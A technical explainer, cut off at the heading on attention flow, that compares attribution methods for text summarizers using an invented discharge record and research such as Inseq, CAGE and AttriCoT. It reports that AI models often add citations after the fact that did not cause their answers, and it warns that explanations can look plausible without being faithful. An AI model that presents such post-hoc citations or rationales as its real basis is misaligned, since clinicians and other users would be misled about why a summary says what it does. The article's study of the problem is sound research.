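# Attention flow, integrated gradients and Shapley values as explanations of text summarizers in medicine, law and finance

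## Summarizers, attributions and the two meanings of faithfulness

A text summarizer is a program that turns one or more long texts, called the source, into a short one. An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source, so a reader can find each one there with a simple search. An abstractive summarizer writes its own sentences. Current abstractive summarizers are neural networks with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) or far more, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why the network wrote one sentence and left out another.

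Attribution methods try to measure how much each part of the input influenced a chosen piece of the output. The resulting set of scores is called an attribution. Attention flow computes the scores from the weights with which the network mixes information from different words. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each word along a path from an "empty" input to the real one. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what each part of the source contributes when it is added to every possible selection of the other parts. Software usually shows the scores as a highlight over the source text, with darker colour for higher scores. It is not obvious what a highlight checks, although it looks like a quick way to check a summary that a doctor, lawyer or financial analyst has to rely on.

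An invented hospital record of four lines will serve as an example:

- (A) Nurse: "Rash after penicillin on day 2"
- (B) Physician: "Penicillin reaction, drug stopped"
- (C) "Discharged on azithromycin"
- (D) "Recheck kidney function in one week"

The summary reads "Allergic to penicillin; went home on azithromycin". Azithromycin is an antibiotic from a different family. The patient's next doctor may well act on this summary without opening the record, whereas an error in a news digest usually misinforms readers about something they were never going to act on. If the summary had left out the allergy, the patient might get penicillin again. It leaves out line D instead, so the kidney test may never happen.

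### How a summarizer writes

Abstractive summarizers write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the source and the summary so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often the likeliest, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole summary r₁, …, rₘ is therefore a product of single steps:

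p(r₁, …, rₘ | source) = p(r₁ | source) × p(r₂ | source, r₁) × … × p(rₘ | source, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

Once the network has written "Allergic to", the token "penicillin" owes its high probability partly to the record and partly to those two words.

Much of the research on explaining summarizers concerns encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns the source into vectors (lists of numbers), one per token, and each vector can draw on the words before and after it. The decoder then uses those vectors to write the summary from left to right. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to restore ordinary text that had been damaged by blanking out stretches and shuffling sentences, then fine-tuned it to summarize news. *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used a training task closer to summarizing, in which a model of 568 million parameters had to write back whole sentences that were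 removed from a document because they shared many words with the rest of it. T5, presented in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), treats every language task as text in and text out, and its largest version has 11 billion parameters.

The language models now in general use have no separate encoder. A decoder-only model receives the instruction and the source as one sequence, then continues it with the summary. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Raffel and colleagues describe this as a frequently cited drawback, because the model's representation of an early line cannot take later lines into account. For example, the model processes the nurse's note in line A without the physician's in line B. Early results were poor. An early decoder-only model, prompted with "TL;DR", scored 8.27 on a standard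 news benchmark, measured by the two-word sequences its summaries shared with human ones. BART scored 21.28, but unlike the decoder-only model, it had been trained on the task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, now call decoder-only models dominant, though they credit the success of the GPT series more than any weakness in the older design. When they compared models of up to about 8 billion parameters, the two designs did about equally well after training on instructions.

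All these models are transformers, and attention is the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it as follows. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are again vectors. To update token i, it multiplies i's query with the key of every token j that i may draw on, divides by the square root of the key's length d, and applies a function called softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of the values under those weights:

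outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ valueⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d)

The network does this many times, in stacked layers and, within each layer, in parallel copies called heads. An encoder-decoder model has a dedicated set of weights from summary tokens to source tokens, called cross-attention. In a decoder-only model, each token's weights are spread across the instruction, the source and the summary so far. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) examined a news summarizer with four decoder layers of eight heads each, so even this small model produces 32 separate sets of weights over the source for every summary token. They chose summarization partly because output and input line up less clearly there than in translation. For instance, no word in the hospital record corresponds to "allergic".

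A gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its input. The network first replaces each input token with a vector, and everything after that is arithmetic. One can therefore pick a single output number, such as the logarithm of the probability of "penicillin", and ask how fast it would rise or fall if one number in the vector for "Rash" changed slightly while all the others stayed fixed. The gradient is the full list of these slopes, and a computer obtains all of them in one backward pass through the network. Developers train models with the same calculation, applied to the parameters instead of the input. A highlight needs one score per word or sentence, so the slopes must be combined. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adds up their absolute values as a simple baseline for its own method. Because a slope describes the effect of a very small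 change, it may not predict the effect of deleting "Rash" altogether.

### Cause, support and omission

Suppose a clinician clicks on "Allergic to penicillin" in a summary, and lines A and B of the record turn yellow. The clinician may conclude that those lines made the model write the phrase, or that the record supports it. If the highlighted lines look important, the clinician may also conclude that the summary covers what matters. These claims about cause, support and omission are separate, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

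Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two fields use the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques. In language processing, it commonly means finding a text that supports a statement, which they call corroborative attribution. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a paper on summaries for analysts, uses the word this way when it links each summary sentence to a passage in the source. In explainability research, it means finding what influenced the model, which Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution. They were referring to the influence of training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the idea to the model's input text. Attention flow, integrated gradients and Shapley values produce attributions in this extended sense, since they all aim to identify which parts of the input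 caused the output.

If the summary had said "went home on penicillin", a search for support would find nothing, because no line says so. A good attribution would still colour some of the text, perhaps line B, and so show the clinician which words the model had probably misread. The attribution would be correct even though the statement was false, so a reader who takes colour to mean "confirmed" would wrongly believe the statement was supported.

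Conversely, a model can make a true statement that the cited text did not cause. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct even though the document played no part in the answer. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiments were added after the fact in this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control they considered necessary and found roughly one such citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Training that rewarded correct answers did not lower the rate.

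Both results concern general knowledge that a model could have memorized. A model cannot have memorized a particular patient's record, so the problem is less likely in a hospital summary, but it can still occur. Azithromycin is a common substitute for patients who cannot take penicillin, so a model trained on medical text might guess it from lines A and B alone.

Omission is a different problem because an attribution starts from something the model wrote. The summary doesn't mention kidney function, so there is nothing to click on, and line D stays uncoloured, just as an irrelevant line about visiting hours would.

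### Explanation faithfulness, plausibility and supported statements

"Faithful", like "attribution", has more than one meaning. People who evaluate summaries call a summary faithful when the source supports its claims, while people who study explanations call an explanation faithful when it matches what happened inside the model. Wallat and colleagues note that the first meaning also appears in work on question answering, where "answer faithfulness" often means only that the cited document supports the answer. It is safer to use "supported statements" for the first meaning and "explanation faithfulness" for the second.

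Worledge and colleagues take a test for support from earlier work. A source P supports a statement s if a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s". "According to the record, the patient went home on azithromycin" passes easily. "According to the record, the patient is allergic to penicillin" passes for most purposes, although a strict reader could object that the notes mention a rash and a reaction, and that not every drug reaction is an allergy. Anyone with the record and the summary can apply the test without knowing anything about the summarizer.

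*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines explanation faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Experts' approval of a highlight is therefore a measure of plausibility.

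A highlight can help people make better decisions without being even roughly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the colours would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

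They most fear an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's workings. The same problem could arise less visibly with the hospital record. Suppose the model did guess azithromycin from the penicillin reaction, but the highlight falls on line C. The statement is supported and the highlight looks perfect, so nobody has reason to worry. The same guess would be wrong for the next patient, who reacted to penicillin in the same way but went home on doxycycline.

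Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, assessed for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two disagree, and they regard the many papers proving one method or another "unfaithful" as unproductive. Under a graded notion, a hospital could ask how often attributions for medication lines in discharge records are wrong, without needing a verdict on the method in general.

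### Who can look inside the model

An answer to that question holds for a particular model, and the methods differ in how much access to the model they require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) makes the usual distinction between black-box access, which allows a user to send inputs and observe outputs, and white-box access, which also covers inner workings such as weights, internal activations and gradients. Attention flow and integrated gradients require white-box access. Shapley values can be computed without it, by running the summarizer on altered versions of the source and measuring what changes.

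The most convenient number is the probability that the model gives to its own words, which some interfaces return, usually as a logarithm. This level of access, between the two, is becoming less common. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide for software written to OpenAI's format, lists the field as always empty. On Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them. That is one user's experience and may reflect a fault rather than a policy. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*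 (2026) states that proprietary interfaces give access to neither attention nor gradients. The strongest current models are offered through such interfaces.

One way around this is to use a second model. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, keep the text that a closed model produced and use a smaller open model to compute how strongly each part of the input affects it. This avoids many calls to the closed model. But the scores describe how the smaller model responds to the text, so treating them as an explanation of the closed model requires a further assumption. A hospital can avoid that assumption by running an open model on its own machines. The method for clinical summaries in *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) requires a setup of this kind because it averages the attention weights from every layer and head.

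Researchers have mostly worked with models whose internals they could inspect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, both small by current standards, on tasks that included summarizing news. *Explainability Meets Text Summarization* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) surveys 17 papers that apply explanation techniques to summarizers. The abstractive models in those papers are mainly BART, T5, PEGASUS and even older networks. The most common technique was scoring the importance of parts of the input, though the survey counts it in eight papers in one passage and eleven in another. Seven papers had people evaluate the summaries, but only two had people evaluate the explanations, with panels of two and three experts. Most of the rest checked the explanations informally or not at all. Dhaini and colleagues find this concerning, particularly for health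 and legal documents, because other research has already found some explanation methods to be unfaithful.

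## Turning a generated summary into a score that can be explained

Most attribution methods come from research on classifiers. A classifier that sorts hospital records into "allergy" and "no allergy" gives one probability per record, and an attribution method divides that number among the words. A summarizer generates its text one token at a time, with a probability for each, so attribution produces a matrix with a score for every pair of input and output tokens. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues explain this in *Inseq* (2023), which introduced a widely used software library of the same name.

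A clinician who clicks on a summary sentence needs only one score per line of the record. To produce those scores, somebody has to choose the number that the attribution explains, called the target score, and a rule for reducing the matrix to one value per line. Either choice can change which line gets the darkest colour.

### Choosing the target score

The simplest target score is the log-probability of a single summary token:

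score = log p(rₜ | source, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

This suits a drug name or a dose, where one word carries most of the risk. For a sentence that runs from token a to token b, the usual choice is the sum:

score = Σₜ₌ₐ…ᵦ log p(rₜ | source, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Because the probabilities of single steps multiply, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence, given the source and the text the model had already written. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses it for stretches of several tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the same sum by the number of tokens, which makes long and short sentences comparable. The division does not change the ranking of source lines for any one sentence.

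To compute the score on a masked source, the software holds the summary fixed. If the model wrote freely without line C, it might produce a different sentence, leaving nothing to compare. The software instead feeds the original tokens back in order, even if the model would now generate different ones, and records the probability of each. This is called teacher forcing, a term from the training of such models. A single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all the tokens, so this takes much less computation than generating a new summary.

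Suppose that masking line C lowers the probability of "went" from 0.8 to 0.5 and that of "azithromycin" from 0.9 to 0.1, while the probabilities of "home" and "on" stay the same. The target score for "went home on azithromycin" falls by ln(0.8/0.5) + ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.47 + 2.20 = 2.67, mostly because of the drug name. Since the change in a log-probability depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, a word whose probability fell from 0.02 to 0.001 would contribute 3.00, more than the drug name, even though the word was unlikely in both cases. With plain probabilities, the default target in Inseq's tutorial, the same word would contribute only 0.019.

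Teacher forcing also works on text the model did not write. A clinician could replace "allergic to penicillin" with "possible penicillin reaction" and ask which lines would have led the model to that wording. Sarti and colleagues caution that the technique has limits when the supplied text is very unlike what the model would produce.

A single word has many causes. The grammar of "went home on" calls for a noun, the record is about antibiotics, and line C names the drug. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, propose asking why a model produced one output instead of another. For two wordings r and r′ that could follow the same beginning, a contrastive target score is:

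score = log p(r | source, summary so far) − log p(r′ | source, summary so far)

Anything that raises both log-probabilities equally cancels out in the contrast. Yin and Neubig report that without a contrast, a common gradient method usually gives the highest score to the word just before the predicted one, which is rarely a useful explanation.

The answer depends on the alternative. If r is "azithromycin" and r′ is "doxycycline", line C should get most of the credit. If r′ is "amoxicillin", a kind of penicillin, lines A and B should matter too, because they should make the model less likely to choose it. A user therefore needs enough medical knowledge to pick a sensible alternative. The two wordings may also have different numbers of tokens. In the tutorial's example, a model might split "helpless" into two pieces and "helpful" into three. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*,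 the software has accepted alternatives of unequal length since version 0.5.0, and by default matches them up from the right-hand end. This makes the calculation possible, but the matched pieces may not be worth comparing.

All these scores require probabilities. When a black-box interface returns only text, one can let the model summarize the masked source and measure how much the new summary resembles the old one:

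score(masked source) = similarity(original summary, summary of the masked source)

The influence of line C is then the similarity with nothing masked minus the similarity with line C masked. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which presents the MExGen toolkit, tests five ways of measuring similarity. One represents each text as a single vector and compares the two vectors. Another, BERTScore, compares the texts word by word, using vectors that reflect each word's context. A third estimates whether one text logically follows from the other.

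On news summaries from a small model related to BART, the five measures ranked the parts of the source fairly similarly, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.95, but their correlations with the log-probability ranking were only 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability wherever it is available and found BERTScore to be among the closest substitutes. But when they showed highlights to 88 machine-learning practitioners, in a test they acknowledge was about plausibility, 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced the summary, while 35% chose the log-probability version.

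A gap of this size is not surprising, because text changes in discrete steps. Masking line A might lower the probability of "Allergic" from 0.9 to 0.6, but the model would still write the same summary, and line A would score zero. Masking an irrelevant line might make the model write "Penicillin allergy" instead, and that line would get credit for a change in wording. Some measures may also rate "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" as close because they share nearly all their words, even though they mean opposite things for the patient.

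### From a matrix to sentence scores

Suppose an attribution method gives the following scores for two words of the hospital summary. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token. The remaining 0.15 in each column belongs to the other lines and to earlier summary words.

| Source word | "Allergic" | "penicillin" |
|---|---|---|
| A: Rash | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A: after | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A: penicillin | 0.10 | 0.20 |
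| A: on | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A: day | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A: 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B: Penicillin | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B: reaction | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B: drug | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: stopped | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding up the entries for each line ranks the nurse's note (A) first, with 0.90 against 0.80 for the physician's (B). Averaging them ranks the physician's note first, with 0.100 against 0.075, and so does taking the largest entry, with 0.30 against 0.25. The model and the attribution method are the same in all three cases.

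Addition favours long sentences because they collect many small scores. Averaging penalizes a sentence for containing words such as "on" and "after". The maximum depends on only one pair of words. For methods whose scores add up to a known total, only addition preserves that total, which is a good reason to prefer it there. But when scores can be negative, addition can cancel them out, so a sentence with one word at +0.5 and another at −0.5 gets zero, the same as a sentence with no influence. The source code of Inseq (2023) offers all three rules and several more. By default, it merges tokens into longer stretches by keeping the score with the largest absolute value, which in this example puts the physician's note first.

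Each score in a table like this one combines many others. Gradient methods give a score for every number in a token's vector, which is 512 scores per pair of tokens in the tutorial's small translation model. By default, Inseq combines these into one score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, then rescales each column to add up to 1. According to the release notes, this makes all scores positive, even for integrated gradients. A reader can therefore no longer tell a word that made "Allergic" more likely from one that made it less likely.

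Rescaling the columns also hides how strongly each summary word depended on the source. In "Allergic to penicillin", the model predicts "to" mostly from patterns of English usage and only slightly from the record. Its rescaled column still adds up to 1, like the column for "penicillin", so if the columns are added together, "to" contributes as much to the final highlight as "penicillin" does. For the columns to show this dependence, the rescaling has to be switched off.

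Even finding the sentences takes some care. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, used Inseq to explain BART and PEGASUS summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections, and merged the token scores into sentence scores. They located sentences by their full stops, so they first replaced the stops in initials, decimal numbers and web and email addresses with placeholders, then ran the summarizer on the altered articles. The replacement is probably harmless in most news stories, but it would be riskier in a medical record full of doses like "2.5 mg".

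Masking whole sentences from the start avoids part of the problem, because every score then belongs to a sentence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this and then break only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words. The first round of scores, however, cannot show whether "Rash" or "day 2" mattered.

### Influence through the summary so far

Part of the influence on each new word comes from the summary written so far (the prefix). Sarti and colleagues show why this matters with an example from translation. A model turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", where "zijn" means "his". For "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar", the word for a male teacher that the model had already written, scored 0.13. The source word "her" had the highest score, 0.21, but the model still got the pronoun wrong. It probably made the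 teacher male when it wrote "leraar" and then used a pronoun that matched.

With an encoder-decoder model, Inseq lets the user leave out the prefix. If they do, the rescaling spreads the total over the source words alone, and "her" seems to have had more influence than it did. With a decoder-only model, Inseq always includes the prefix because the source and the summary form a single sequence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object to the common practice of discarding the prefix scores and adding up what is left. Their method, CAGE, passes the prefix's share back to the source. It first sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores for each summary token so that they add up to 1. The total influence of source part s on token t is then:

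totalₜ(s) = directₜ(s) + Σₖ directₜ(k) × totalₖ(s)

where k runs over the earlier summary tokens. For example, let "Allergic" draw 0.4 of its influence from line A and 0.6 from line B. Let "penicillin" draw 0.1 from line A, 0.4 from line B and 0.5 from the word "Allergic". Line A's total influence on "penicillin" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and line B's is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Discarding the prefix would have left 0.1 and 0.4, which makes line A look a quarter as important as line B instead of nearly half.

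In tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE improved the measured quality of attributions by up to 40% on average and by 134% in the best case. Walker and Ewetz chose tasks with several steps of reasoning because their sentence-level method gives the same result as the older practice when the output is a single sentence. The gain could therefore be small for a two-line hospital summary. The formula also assumes that influence multiplies along a chain of words, and because it drops negative scores, it cannot show that a line made a word less likely. Walker and Ewetz present the method as a simplified way of tracing influence and do not claim that it reproduces the network's computation.

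### Models that reason before they summarize

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some providers hide it from the user. Given the hospital record, such a model might first write "Allergy: penicillin. Discharge drug: azithromycin" and then compose the summary largely from these notes. If z stands for the reasoning text, the probability of the summary is a sum over everything the model might have written there:

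p(summary | source) = Σ_z p(z | source) × p(summary | source, z)

Teacher forcing with the original reasoning held fixed explains only the last factor. If someone masks line C but leaves the model's note about azithromycin in place, the model can copy the drug from that note. Line C then appears to have had almost no influence, even though the model might not have written the note without it.

Wei and colleagues measure both kinds of influence with a method called AttriCoT. They remove each sentence of the input and of the reasoning in turn, record how the log-probability of every later sentence changes, and fit a linear formula:

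score(sentence t) ≈ constant + Σₛ αₛ × [input sentence s is present] + Σₖ βₖ × [earlier output sentence k is present]

In the hospital example, line C would get a small α and the note about azithromycin a large β. Both measure direct effects, so finding line C's total effect would still require tracing the note back to the record, much as CAGE does.

This tracing made a large difference in work on AI agents, which take many steps and refer back to their own earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared ordinary one-step attribution with a recursive version that traces each intermediate message back through its own context. On a benchmark of agent conversations, with averaged attention weights as the scores, one-step attribution found 18% of the true sources and the recursive version found 87%. The one-step method tended to stop at the model's own intermediate messages. *Tracing the Evidence*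 (2026) addresses the same problem for models that reason about images.

However, not every line of the reasoning influences the output. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that a few sentences, typically those that plan or backtrack, have an outsized effect on what follows. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and the remaining steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. They cut the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. A reader who sees "azithromycin" in the reasoning therefore can't assume that the summary got it from there. These results come mostly from tasks with a definite final answer, whereas writing a summary involves many small decisions about what to include, so the reasoning may stay influential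 for longer.

The crude similarity score has an unexpected advantage for closed reasoning models, because the model writes new reasoning as well as a new summary from the masked source. The score therefore captures the masked text's influence by every route, including through the hidden reasoning. It is also very noisy, because two runs on the same record may differ even with nothing masked. Averaging over several runs per masked source would reduce the noise but multiply the computation.

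### Inseq in practice

Inseq connects models from Hugging Face's Transformers library with attribution methods, mostly from the Captum library. It generates a summary of the source text, or accepts one from the user, and then attributes it step by step. It can also record each token's probability alongside the attribution scores, which helps users notice words the model was unsure about.

The project is still active, though releases have been irregular. piwheels' *inseq* lists version 0.6.0 in April 2024 and version 0.7.0 almost two years later, in February 2026. Gitpedia's *Inseq* says version 0.7.0 added interactive visualizations and new ways of merging scores. Version 0.7.1 followed in March 2026 and is the current release on the Python Package Index. The tutorial and source code that document the defaults above predate version 0.7, so anyone who publishes highlights made with Inseq should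 state the target score and merging rules.

Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models* lists three variants of integrated gradients but only one method for Shapley values, GradientSHAP, an approximation that relies on gradients and so needs white-box access. It does not list attention flow. The library returns the raw attention weights, which the tutorial averages over all heads and layers by default, and leaves the user to work out how information travelled from one layer to the next.

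## Attention weights, attention rollout and attention flow

When Inseq or the clinical method in *From Attribution to Abstention* averages attention weights over all layers, it treats a weight on a word's position as a weight on the word itself. This is correct only in the first layer, where the vector at the position of "Rash" represents just that word and its place in the text. That layer then adds a mixture of vectors from other positions, so in the second layer a weight on the same position also covers information from "penicillin", "Nurse" and the other words. In a deep model, each vector may end up containing some information from every word it could draw on.

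Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how fast attention weights lose their connection to single words from layer to layer. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the first layer, the attention weights ranked the words much as this masking test did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. In layers two to four the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.10, so the weights were a poor guide to which words affected the prediction. By the last layer it had risen only to 0.29. The weights in the upper layers were nearly uniform.

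They addressed this by tracing the weights back to the input words with two algorithms, attention rollout and attention flow. Both assume that attention weights are worth tracing. Researchers had been debating that assumption since the year before, in work on models with only one attention layer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied an older design in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer then weighs the resulting vectors. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

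The first test in "Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Over ten collections of texts, the average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and with deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. When a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent network, the agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The paper suggests that agreement is low with the recurrent network because it mixes information from different words before attention weighs them. The lower layers of a transformer also mix information in this way.

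For its second test, "Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights at random. It also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. One film review got a strongly negative rating with most of the attention on "waste", and got the same rating when the attention was moved to "was". The search found such alternatives for many texts in every collection.

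One of the two collections of hospital discharge summaries was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that nearly settle the diagnosis by themselves. Drug names in a record may do the same. But when the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same answer, presumably because no particular word indicates that a patient doesn't have the disease.

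Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but disputed the second, the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model, but the search bypassed that component and set new weights for each text separately. The film reviews in the collection average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to one number, so, as one would expect, many sets of weights lead to the same number. They also thought the standard was too strict, because attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

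In their own experiments, they first tested models whose attention weights were fixed to be equal for all words. On news topics this made almost no difference (F1, an accuracy measure, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so they dropped the news collections, arguing that attention cannot explain a task that does not need it. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained whole models to make the original predictions while attending to other words. This worked, but the alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

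Finally they handed the weights to a much simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help it:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews | Short film comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
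| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original attention weights performed better than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. This does not show that they are faithful explanations, because a word can be useful for a task in general even if the model did not rely on it for a particular text.

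Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject the formal arguments against attention as incorrect, and extract from the weights an "efficient" part that they find has a causal role in the model's output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions Bastings and Filippova's more practical objection that other methods for measuring importance already exist, so it is unclear why anyone needs attention to be faithful. One answer is that using attention takes little extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway.

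Neither of the 2019 papers tested models that generate text. A summarizer produces probabilities for a whole vocabulary at every step, so alternative attention weights that leave its output unchanged should be harder to find than for a yes-or-no classifier. But the mixing problem should be worse, because a summarizer has many attention layers.

### What attention heads do in a summarizer

The closest study of summarizers is *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* by Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019). In heatmaps from a news summarizer, they found heads that seemed to specialize, the kind of pattern that makes attention look like an explanation. Most encoder heads attended to neighbouring words, but some decoder heads focused on people, organizations or days of the week, and one on place names.

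The pattern did not hold for every article. A head that usually attended to names did not do so in a story about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong. A second model, identical except for its random seed, had no head that attended to locations, although its summaries scored about as well.

In the follow-up paper, Baan and colleagues found that the most specialized heads directed about 30% of their attention to names, which made up only about 10% of the words in the articles. The other 70% of the attention went elsewhere. They then switched off one head at a time and compared 1,000 summaries with human-written ones, using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Switching off a single head made no statistically significant difference, except for one head trained specifically to copy words from the article. When they let the model prune its own heads, it removed 34 of the 64, and ROUGE-1 fell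 from 38.76 to 38.67. The location head was among those removed, but all the heads that track neighbouring positions remained.

A variant of attention that gives most words a weight of exactly zero set 97% of the encoder's weights to zero with little effect on the summaries. More heads mattered individually than with standard attention, but pruning could still remove 43 of them, and one of the few remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

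A hospital should interpret the ROUGE scores cautiously. They average over whole summaries, so they could hide a head's role in getting a place name or a drug name right. Other heads may also compensate when one is missing. Both possibilities are reasons not to show a clinician the heatmap of a single head, since it doesn't show whether the summary depended on that head. Rollout and flow avoid choosing a head, usually by averaging over all of them.

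### Attention rollout

A transformer layer does not replace a word's vector with the output of attention. It adds the output to the vector, through what is called a residual connection, so part of each word stays where it was. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by mixing each layer's attention matrix W, averaged over heads, in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

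A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first:

rollout = A_L × A_{L−1} × … × A₁

The entry for an upper position i and an input word j is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. The method assumes that information divides at each step in proportion to the weights.

Take two words from line B of the hospital record, "Penicillin" and "reaction", in an encoder with two layers. After the identity has been mixed in, let the weights be:

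| Position being updated | Weight on "Penicillin" | Weight on "reaction" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, "reaction" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 1, "Penicillin" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, "reaction" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Rollout attributes 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49 of the final vector for "reaction" to the word "Penicillin" and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51 to "reaction" itself. The raw attention in layer 2, before mixing, was 0.6 on "Penicillin" and 0.4 on "reaction". Rollout reverses the order, mostly because of the residual connections.

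The equal mixture is a convention. It would be accurate if attention always contributed as much to the new vector as the old vector did, but nothing in a transformer ensures this. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads through the layers rather than an exact account of how the vectors change.

Rollout scores also don't depend on the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies the same formula to images, notes that the scores are the same whichever class the model predicts. In a summarizer, the scores at the position after "went home on" are fixed before the software picks the next word. They would be identical for "azithromycin" and "doxycycline", so they can't be used to answer the contrastive question of why the model wrote one and not the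 other. The same is true of attention flow in its original form.

### Attention flow

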